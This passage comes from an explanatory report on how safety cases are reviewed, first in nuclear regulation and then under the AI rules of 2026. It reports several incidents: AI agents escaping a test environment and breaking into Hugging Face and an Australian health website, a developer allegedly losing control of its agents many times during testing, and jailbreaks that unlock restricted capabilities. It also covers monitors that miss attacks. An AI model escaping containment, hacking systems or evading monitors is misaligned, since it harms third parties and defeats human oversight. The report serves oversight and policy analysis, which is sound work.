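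ONR invited public comment from 27 July to 18 September 2026 on a revision of its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain these targets. It expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026).

Publishing the reasons for individual decisions lets outsiders check whether a regulator is consistent. ONR publishes assessment reports for many of its permissions, so an engineer elsewhere could notice that it had accepted an assumption at one site and rejected it at another. The regulator has to spend time writing and redacting these reports. People can also come to treat guidance as rules, and Fingleton thinks this has happened in the nuclear industry.

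### Appeals and courts

Under the British offshore rules, only the operator can appeal, whereas US nuclear law also lets anyone whose interests a licence may affect request a hearing. A board of three judges within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, has traditionally heard these objections.

In one such hearing, the board overturned a technical judgement by the NRC's staff. A group of power companies wanted to store spent nuclear fuel in Utah, near an air force training range, and the staff were satisfied that the risk of a fighter jet hitting the store was low enough. The state of Utah disagreed. In March 2003 the board put the probability at just over four in a million a year, above the limit of one in a million, and blocked the licence. The companies then argued that the storage casks would survive most crashes. The board accepted this in 2005,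 and the NRC issued the licence in 2006, almost nine years after the application. The hearings caused only part of that delay, but few private objectors could have kept up such a technical dispute for as long as the state did.

Ordinary courts seldom reassess the engineering, but they can find large gaps in a regulator's work. In 2012 a US appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not properly considered leaks and fires at spent fuel pools, and the NRC issued no final reactor licences for about two years while it redid the analysis.

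In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers promised to extend recent limits on court challenges to nuclear site licensing. Their aim of deterring weak and repetitive claims is reasonable, but people outside the industry have few other ways to contest a regulator's acceptance of a safety case.

### Audit and international peer review

An auditor can reopen a sample of accepted safety cases and assess them again. In the earlier invented example, 12.5% of the cases that one reviewer accepted were flawed. Suppose an auditor whose errors are independent of the reviewer's catches 70% of those flaws. The chance of finding at least one flawed case in a sample of *n* is then

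P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − 0.125 × 0.7)^*n*

This gives about 60% for ten cases and 84% for twenty. A regulator that receives only a few cases a year would therefore learn slowly from audits, and each audit would come after the activity had begun. But inspectors who know that someone may reopen any of their work have a reason to do all of it carefully.

Peer reviewers from other countries usually examine the regulator as a whole. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service, a government invites a team of foreign regulators to compare its laws, staffing and methods with the agency's safety standards. The team makes recommendations, which the government doesn't have to follow, and often returns a few years later to see what has changed.

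A 2007 mission to Japan shows how such a review can examine the right subjects and still miss the seriousness of a problem. The team concluded that the nuclear regulator was effectively independent of the government agency that promoted nuclear power, and suggested making this clearer in law. It also recommended clarifying how the regulator shared its work with a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission. After the Fukushima accident four years later, the parliamentary inquiry described the regulators as captured.

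Foreign reviewers also depend on what the host shows them. In a European peer review of nuclear fire safety, ONR reviewed the British sites itself. It found three areas for improvement and no fundamental shortfall across the industry, according to Professional Security's *Nuclear review*. Foreign regulators can compare such findings with practice at home, but they won't know the sites as well as ONR does.

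### A risk case from a third party

A regulator could also obtain a risk case from an outside group, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. The group would need the full file, a deadline and a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome. The regulator would then answer each serious objection when it publishes the reasons for its decision.

No nuclear regulator is known to do exactly this, but Sweden came close when it reviewed a plan to bury spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters at Forsmark. Environmental groups could use money from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which the industry pays into, to scrutinise the plan. They argued that the copper might corrode much faster than the industry's waste company expected. In January 2018 the Swedish radiation safety regulator recommended approval. On the same day an environmental court advised the government not to give permission unless the company resolved the doubts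 about corrosion. The company supplied more evidence, and the government approved the repository in January 2022, almost 11 years after the application.

The objectors didn't win, but they forced the company to defend one of its most important assumptions. A risk case is one-sided by design and may contain weak objections that take months to answer. A regulator could limit the time spent on these by commissioning risk cases only where an undetected mistake would be catastrophic.

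### One body reviews and another decides

Full separation goes further than any of these checks. The reviewer gives its finding to a different organisation, which makes the decision. Two organisations are harder to capture than one, and the second has no review of its own to defend and can ask basic questions about the safety case.

Until the end of 2024, France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, had a separate technical institute, IRSN, assess operators' safety files. ASN had about 500 staff and IRSN about 1,700. An operator sent its file to ASN, which passed it to IRSN. IRSN's experts questioned the operator and wrote an opinion. On major questions, ASN also consulted a standing group of experts. ASN then made the decision, except that the government authorised the creation of new plants. IRSN published its opinions, so anyone could see when ASN departed from them.

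ASN also kept some specialists of its own. When engineers found too much carbon in parts of the new Flamanville reactor's steel vessel, ASN's pressure equipment staff and IRSN analysed the problem together. In 2017 ASN allowed the vessel to go into service but required the operator, EDF, to replace its lid by the end of 2024. ASN later let EDF keep the lid until the first refuelling stop.

In 2023 the French government proposed merging the two bodies, partly to speed up decisions as it prepared to build more reactors. Many IRSN staff protested that this would weaken independent expertise. Parliament first rejected the merger, then passed it in 2024, and a single authority took over in January 2025. The law requires it to distinguish the people who assess a file from those who prepare the decision, so France now separates the two roles within one organization instead of between two.

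The most obvious fault of a two-body system is delay, because each case has to wait in two queues. Blurred responsibility may be more dangerous. Before Fukushima, Japan's regulator assessed reactor applications and the Nuclear Safety Commission checked them again, so each could feel reassured by the other's work. Japan replaced both with a single regulator in 2012.

The decision-maker may also lack the expertise to judge the review. In the Forsmark case, the regulator was in favour and a court had doubts, but few ministers know enough about copper chemistry to settle such a dispute. A decision-maker in that position can defer to the reviewer, which makes the second body pointless, or keep asking for more opinions.

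Full separation is therefore worth considering only if the deciding body has enough specialists to question the reviewer, as ASN did. Otherwise, an advisory committee that reports in public offers much of the same protection and leaves one body clearly responsible.

### Too few experts for two bodies

Any second check needs qualified reviewers, and a new body will probably recruit them from the regulator. Suppose that of 300 flawed safety cases, the regulator catches 70% and lets 90 through. After losing some of its best specialists to the new body, it catches only 55% and lets 135 through. If the new body catches a fifth of those, 108 flawed cases still go ahead, more than before the second check was added. The new body would have to catch a third of the 135 to bring the number back down to 90.

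Hiring consultants may not solve this. Fingleton found that some nuclear regulators and operators outsource much of their assessment work, and that this weakens regulators' direct scrutiny. If both bodies hire consultants from the same few firms, the second check may repeat the errors of the first.

The Environment Agency told ministers in September 2026 that securing enough nuclear expertise would be "critical", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The UK government plans to raise pay for highly specialised regulatory jobs, but only if the regulators change their culture. A committee can bring in foreign or recently retired experts for a few weeks a year without taking staff from the regulator.

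### Fingleton's case against more layers

Britain's 2025 nuclear review, led by John Fingleton, is the best argument for keeping the system simpler. Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and attributes much of this to fragmented, overcautious regulation. Projects need several approvals, any one of which can stop them, and the paperwork can run to tens of thousands of pages. Safety cases have become so long and technical that reviewers find them harder to assess and people may overlook what matters. If he is right, more review can make a plant less safe as well as more expensive.

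Fingleton's most direct evidence comes from the defence sector. Rolls-Royce, the technical authority, had its own controls, but both the second and third lines of defence examined the technical detail again. The defence nuclear regulator then took on part of the third line's job. Fingleton wants the first line to do most of the technical review and the second to look closely only at high-risk areas. The third line would check that the management arrangements work, and the regulator would stay outside the three lines.

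Workers at Winfrith, a former reactor site, had been removing asbestos for four years under an approved plan when responsibility passed to a different regulator. The approval was withdrawn, and the site operator had to get its own asbestos licence even though its contractor already held one. These changes delayed the work by a year, which cost about £8.5 million, but didn't alter how anyone did the work.

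These examples are stronger evidence against some checks than others. At Winfrith, one regulator disregarded another's approval, which is different from a committee examining a major decision once. The review also omits references for its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, and readers therefore can't tell how typical the cases are. Some of the caution came from operators. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like it, but the regulator said nobody had asked.

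Fingleton accepts some forms of second review. He proposes a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members, which could hold public hearings and would have the final say on major decisions. The independent members could question the work of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), but the chief nuclear inspector, who also runs ONR, would preside unless there was a conflict of interest.

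The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but its version of the commission is narrower. It would resolve issues on which regulators can't agree, and the government expects it to be fully working by summer 2028. A safety flaw that every regulator had missed would cause no disagreement, so it might never reach the commission. Ministers also plan to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its work, which could add to the pressure to approve.

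Regulators and industry welcomed the review. According to Out-Law News, ONR said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping rigorous safety standards. In *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026), ONR described a commission as the long-term solution and said that ONR had become the interim lead regulator, coordinating six bodies. The head of the Nuclear Industry Association called the report an "unprecedented opportunity" (*Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*, World Nuclear News). Wildlife groups objected, mainly to proposals on protected habitats, which have little to do with safety cases.

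The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only ten of the 47 recommendations by September 2026 (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*).

The review makes a strong case against having several bodies repeat the same technical assessment, but a much weaker one against a check that covers only a few major decisions, has a deadline and addresses a question the regulator hasn't asked. A government that wants an extra check should choose one that targets the particular mistake it expects the regulator to make.

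| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessment and sign-off staff | Managers softening a finding to suit the decision | Both groups share an employer and its assumptions |
| Standing expert committee | Errors nobody else checks, and attachment to the regulator's own early advice | The regulator may choose the members, from a small profession |
| Published guidance and reasons | Hidden favours and inconsistent decisions | Outsiders may lack the evidence or skill to spot a mistake |
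| Appeals and court review | Wrongful refusals, and wrongful acceptances if outsiders can object | Objectors need money and expertise, and courts rarely reassess the engineering |
| Audit and international peer review | Capture and poor methods that insiders no longer notice | Findings come late, and the regulator may ignore them |
| Commissioned risk case | Confirmation bias shared by producer and regulator | The regulator still judges the objections to its own view |
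| Separate reviewing and deciding bodies | One organisation controlling both the finding and the decision | Blurred responsibility, delay and a decision-maker who may not understand the review |

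## Who reviews and who decides under the AI rules of 2026

No law in the European Union, the United States or Britain requires a developer to get a regulator to accept a safety case before it trains or releases a frontier model. The developer writes the safety documents and decides whether to go ahead. Governments mostly act afterwards, and some of them can do little more than ask for access.

### The European Union

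The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

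Most large developers meet these duties through a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

#### The model report

Under the code, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. This report is the closest thing to a safety case in current AI law. The developer must describe the model, document its risk assessment and safeguards, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail and explain how it decided to proceed.

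A developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of release. It can instead send an interim version that day and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the office may first see the complete argument three weeks after the public starts using the model.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both this code and California law. The framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, but it also decides what that level is and whether the model is below it. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight.

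The code also calls for independent external evaluators. The developer chooses them and includes their reports in the model report. It can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Evaluators can report that they think the model is dangerous, but they can't block its release.

#### The Commission's powers since August 2026

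The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can:

1. demand documents and information from the provider;
2. evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, when the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk;
3. order the provider to comply, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern;
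4. restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it;
5. fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission reviews models and makes decisions about them only after release, when its role is much like a nuclear regulator's. It can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a dangerous model, so some of the people involved in the review have no part in the decision. But the Commission selects both the panel and the outside experts. It also runs programmes to build up Europe's AI industry, which gives it a mild version of the conflict of interest that offshore regulators had.

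A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. Filing doesn't automatically suspend the decision. On complex technical matters, the judges usually look for clear errors instead of redoing the assessment, but they can cancel, reduce or increase fines.

Other people have far less chance of a hearing. To challenge a Commission decision, someone who thinks it missed a danger would normally have to show that the decision concerned them directly and individually. Often there would be no decision to challenge, because the Commission doesn't formally accept a weak model report by reading it and doing nothing.

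### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months.

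None of these documents needs state approval. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, for instance when a developer breaks its own framework or makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore comply more easily with a weak framework than with a demanding one.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties close to California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier version had no approval stage, so the developer would still have been the first to judge the risk.

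Illinois's SB 315 adds a reviewer by requiring independent audits from 2028. An auditor can reveal that a company isn't doing what it promised, which would be hard to discover from the company's own reports. But the audit requirement doesn't give the auditor a say over the company's next release.

Two California bills from 2025 are about the reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection if they were later sued for harm. Developers could still release models without a certificate, so the protection would in effect be an incentive to accept review. A private body competing for their business might be tempted to certify too easily. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and would set up a public register and a way to report misconduct. These measures address independence,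 but a company couldn't use the register to judge how good an auditor is at finding flaws in a safety case.

State AI laws may change. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some of them.

### The US federal government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking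 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that any foreign person, even inside the United States, would have needed a government licence to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for its customers.

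The government acted on a warning that a jailbreak could give Fable 5 the abilities of the more restricted Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the warning. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

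For those 18 days the United States had something like a regulator that both reviewed and decided, but there was no safety case and no published standard for one to meet. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic referred to "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. A model could be judged acceptable on that risk and still be unsafe in the hands of an authorised user.

The government also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

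### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with four layers of checks:

- **Controls:** the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
- **Internal team:** staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
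- **Outside auditor or evaluator:** an independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
- **Board committee:** an independent committee of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The arrangement resembles the three lines model, with an outside reviewer added. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with them on the work, as OpenAI did with its embedded assessors.

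The auditor's task is also narrow. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". If a company designs a monitor to catch 80% of attempted cyberattacks and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, although it misses one attack in five. A safety case would address whether 80% is enough, but the accord doesn't call for one.

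The board committee comes closest to an independent decision-maker. It must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord doesn't expressly give it a veto over training or release. The signatories acknowledge that turning these steps into law later may make sense.

### California's suit against OpenAI

When nobody has to approve a model in advance, a court may judge the developer's precautions after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices.

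Both sides agree that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, which OpenAI itself disclosed. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) points out.

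OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published. If other developers have the same problem, that may help explain why OpenAI's precautions failed, but it doesn't show that the precautions were adequate.

California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and use secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, according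 to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Losing those profits and having to follow the court orders would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

In the terms of a safety case, California has written a risk case, and a court will decide whether to accept it. This reverses the usual burden of proof in a safety case, since the state has to show that OpenAI acted unlawfully. Unlike most reviewers, a court can order a company to hand over internal records. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas largely with public information and redacted material. But a trial may take years, and by then the models at issue will be long out of date.

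Judges could still decide what a developer may build next. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that Florida is seeking restrictions on OpenAI's future model development in a child safety case.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models and advises the government and developers. As of early December 2026, it had no legal power to stop a model and still depended on developers for access. In September, the government named Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her appointments may give the institute's advice more weight with ministers, but a general power to refuse a release would need legislation.

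Britain has instead sought more pledges from developers. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed in December to ten principles for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit conference organisation, drafted the principles after King Charles hosted a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.

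Australia plans to assign enforcement and technical expertise to separate bodies. On 10 November its government announced that a new regulator would enforce mandatory protections, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks. The announcement followed a review of an incident in which OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website. It included no draft law, start date or thresholds, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), so nobody yet knows whether the regulator could stop a release or only penalise a company afterwards.

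### The industry's planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create their own reviewer. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. No launch has been confirmed.

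SAFA would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies were still considering whether SAFA should assess models itself. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies haven't announced who would appoint SAFA's board or whether SAFA could punish a member that ignored its findings.

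SAFA's model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf, but the two are less alike than the comparison suggests. A federal agency has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, and most brokers can't do business with the public unless they belong to it. Without that supervision and compulsory membership, SAFA would be closer to a trade association with a testing laboratory. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body with US government backing.

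A shared reviewer could still improve on the accord, because a developer that had to use SAFA couldn't look for a more lenient auditor. That benefit disappears if the developer can leave. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back products may be forming a cartel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver to let companies coordinate on safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

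### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who writes the document | Who examines it | Who can stop the activity, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer | External evaluators, in most cases, and the AI Office | Developer before release; Commission afterwards |
| California SB 53 | Developer | No required reviewer; the state receives some reports | Developer; a court, if the attorney general sues |
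| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | A state office oversees developers but doesn't approve models | Developer; the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Independent auditor, from 2028 | Developer; the audit is not an approval |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No safety case required | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Developer; Commerce has separately used export controls to block access |
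| White House accord | No safety case required | Internal team and an auditor that works with the company | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee |
| United Kingdom | No safety case required | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Developer |
| Australia, proposed | Developer | Independent evaluators and the safety institute | Not yet settled |

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for the registration before they launch. Much of the assessment concerns prohibited content, including political content, so a company can pass it without arguing that its model will not cause a catastrophe.

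### Should a regulator have to accept the case first?

The best argument for requiring a regulator's acceptance is that some harm can't be undone, and neither can the publication of a model's weights. But the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so requiring approval for every release would not have prevented it. To prevent a similar attack, the requirement would have to cover dangerous training runs and tests inside the company. Regulators would then decide on research as well as products, which is a much larger intrusion.

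A common requirement would also help developers that want to be careful. If every developer needed acceptance, a company that paused, as OpenAI did in the autumn, would lose less by waiting.

Opponents often warn that governments would abuse the power. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told *The Register* that even the voluntary order could open the way to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was challenging the label in court. The danger is real, but the government blocked Anthropic's models in June using export controls, without any licensing law. A law with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal might restrain officials better than those controls did.

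The lack of an agreed standard is a harder objection to answer. Nobody can demonstrate a yearly risk of 10^-7 for a frontier model, and the EU code largely lets developers set the acceptable level of risk. A regulator that had to accept or reject a safety case might accept whatever was well written, or demand proof that nobody could supply. Formal acceptance could also give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

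Expertise is scarce as well. ETV Bharat reports industry concerns that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the skills and money to examine frontier models properly. If six developers each released a major model every two months, a regulator would have 36 cases a year to review. This would take roughly 12 full-time reviewers if each case needed four person-months, the effort that outsiders put into DeepMind's scheming case, and 72 if each needed 24. A government could afford 72 reviewers, since France's nuclear safety institute was many times larger, but hiring that many people who could find the flaws in a safety case would be much harder.

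Those reviewers would also need to work quickly. If each review took six months, every developer in the example would have three models waiting at any time, and some of those might fix dangerous faults in the models already in use. Large companies can survive delays better than small ones, so requiring acceptance could protect incumbents from competition. A threshold based on computing power or revenue would spare most small developers, but it would miss a dangerous model from a company below it. Developers could also launch first in countries without the requirement.

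A government could start with a waiting period instead. The developer would send its full model report 30 days before release or before a major training run, and could go ahead unless the regulator objected. The EU already receives the report, but too late to use it before release, and the US government has settled on up to 30 days for its voluntary access. But an understaffed regulator might let the deadline pass without reading the report, and the developer could then present the regulator's silence as approval.

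Full acceptance is easier to justify for the few models whose developers themselves can't rule out the most dangerous capabilities. The safety cases for these models have to rely on safeguards, which the developers have a strong interest in believing adequate. A regulator could examine each case closely because there would be so few. But developers would have a new reason to report that their models fell just short of those capabilities, so someone outside the company would have to check that claim too.

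## Updating the case through the system's life

Even if a regulator had to accept every safety case in advance, it would be accepting a system as it stood on one day. The reasons for approval can stop holding in four ways:

- **The system changes.** The developer trains the model further or connects it to new tools.
- **Its use changes.** Staff who had a model for writing code start using it to manage passwords.
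- **New evidence contradicts the old.** A test turns out to have been faulty, or a forecast fails.
- **Attackers learn.** They find a prompt that gets past a safeguard and share it. The safeguard then protects less, although nobody has altered it.

Evidence can change while a design stays the same, as it did for the graphite cores of two British nuclear power stations, Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B. NEI Magazine reported that the regulator, ONR, accepted a revised safety case for the cores, with recommendations. In 2018 the operator, EDF, found that bricks in a Hunterston reactor were cracking faster than it had predicted. The case allowed up to 350 cracks. EDF kept the reactor shut and argued in a new case that the core would be safe with up to 700. ONR let the reactor restart in August 2020, for only about six months of operation.

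OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. The Hugging Face incident raised doubts about how well the company could contain its models, and early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities made it less certain how capable the model was. Either reason would have justified reopening a safety case.

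### From design to retirement

| Stage | What the producer updates | Who must see it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Outline of the argument, planned safeguards, conditions that would stop the project | Reviewer, and the decision-maker before training starts |
| Training | Test results from saved versions, incidents, abilities that appear earlier than forecast | Manager responsible for the run; reviewer and decision-maker if a claim fails |
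| Internal deployment | Teams, tools and permissions covered; monitoring results | Reviewer and decision-maker before staff get access |
| Release | Public users, safeguards as they will run, predicted failure rates | Reviewer and decision-maker beforehand; the regulator where the law requires it |
| Modification | Every claim that the change affects | Depends on how much harm the change could do |
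| Retirement | Remaining copies, remaining users, other systems that rely on the model | Decision-maker, customers and the owners of those other systems |

A project can lose its approval during training. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a critical capability threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept Astra's workloads paused until it had moved them all to a more secure setup.

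A safety case can no longer claim that the model is isolated once the model moves from training to internal use. According to IT之家, OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, but once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, source code and internal systems.

Retiring a system takes less work, but still some. British nuclear operators control decommissioning by the same principles they use for changes to a working plant. A developer that retires a model still has to protect the weights from theft and check whether another safety case relies on the model, for example because it monitors a newer one. If the developer published the weights, it can only stop supporting the model, because others can keep running it.

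### Fixed intervals and named triggers

A producer can update a case at fixed intervals, after events named in advance, or both. British regulators use both.

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require offshore operators to thoroughly review their safety case within five years of its first acceptance, and at least every five years after that. Operators must send the authority a summary within 28 days of each review. The authority can also order an extra review. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* says it is most likely to do so if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation or the way people run it.

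If an operator revises its case in the fourth year, the next full review is still due in the fifth. HSE assesses only the parts of the case that the revision covers, so its approval of a revision for a new pump doesn't show that the rest of the case is still sound.

Nuclear operators set their own review arrangements within their licence conditions. ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors, describes a typical system of short reviews (for example, every year), full reviews (for example, every ten years) and exceptional reviews after incidents. In a full review, the operator compares its plant with current standards for new plants, looks for ageing that could limit the plant's life, and makes any reasonably practicable improvements. AI developers could usefully copy the comparison with current standards, because a year-old safety case may contain no mistakes and still describe weaker monitoring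 than the developer now knows how to build.

Ten years is far too long an interval for AI. OpenAI has committed to reconsidering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

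Scheduled updates help with slow changes that nobody reports, and triggers help with sudden ones. But a trigger only works if someone notices the event and admits that it counts. A commitment such as "We will update the case if risk increases materially" leaves that judgement to people who would rather not stop. A better trigger specifies a measurement, its threshold, who watches it and what staff must restrict at that point. DeepMind's outside reviewers likewise wanted the scheming case to specify the behaviour that would invalidate it.

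Losing information should also trigger an update to the safety case. If a monitor goes offline for a day, the developer doesn't know whether its claims still hold, even though it has seen no new sign of danger.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, has done much to develop the idea. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a carmaker claims that its cars pass too close to a cyclist at most once in 100,000 encounters. If they do so once in 10,000, the carmaker has to correct its safety case without waiting for a collision.

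Buhl and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. If a developer's safety case includes an estimate of how often a model refuses harmful requests, the developer should track the actual rate after release.

Some failures are hard to count because the safeguard that failed, such as a monitor that missed an attack, is also the one that should have recorded the failure. The developer can estimate how many attacks a monitor misses by planting harmless imitation attacks and measuring how many it catches. The developer can also check a random sample of ordinary conversations by hand, though finding rare failures may require a very large sample.

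Indicators can also cover management. ONR's inspectors look at how many changes to a plant are physically complete but not formally closed out. A high number suggests problems with training or management, and staff may be working from drawings and instructions that no longer match the plant. An AI developer could count the models in use whose safety cases still describe an earlier version.

### A safeguard that fails more often than claimed

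In an invented example, a developer claims that its safeguard fails on at most 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. Before release, the developer sent the model 30,000 harmful requests, and the safeguard stopped all of them.

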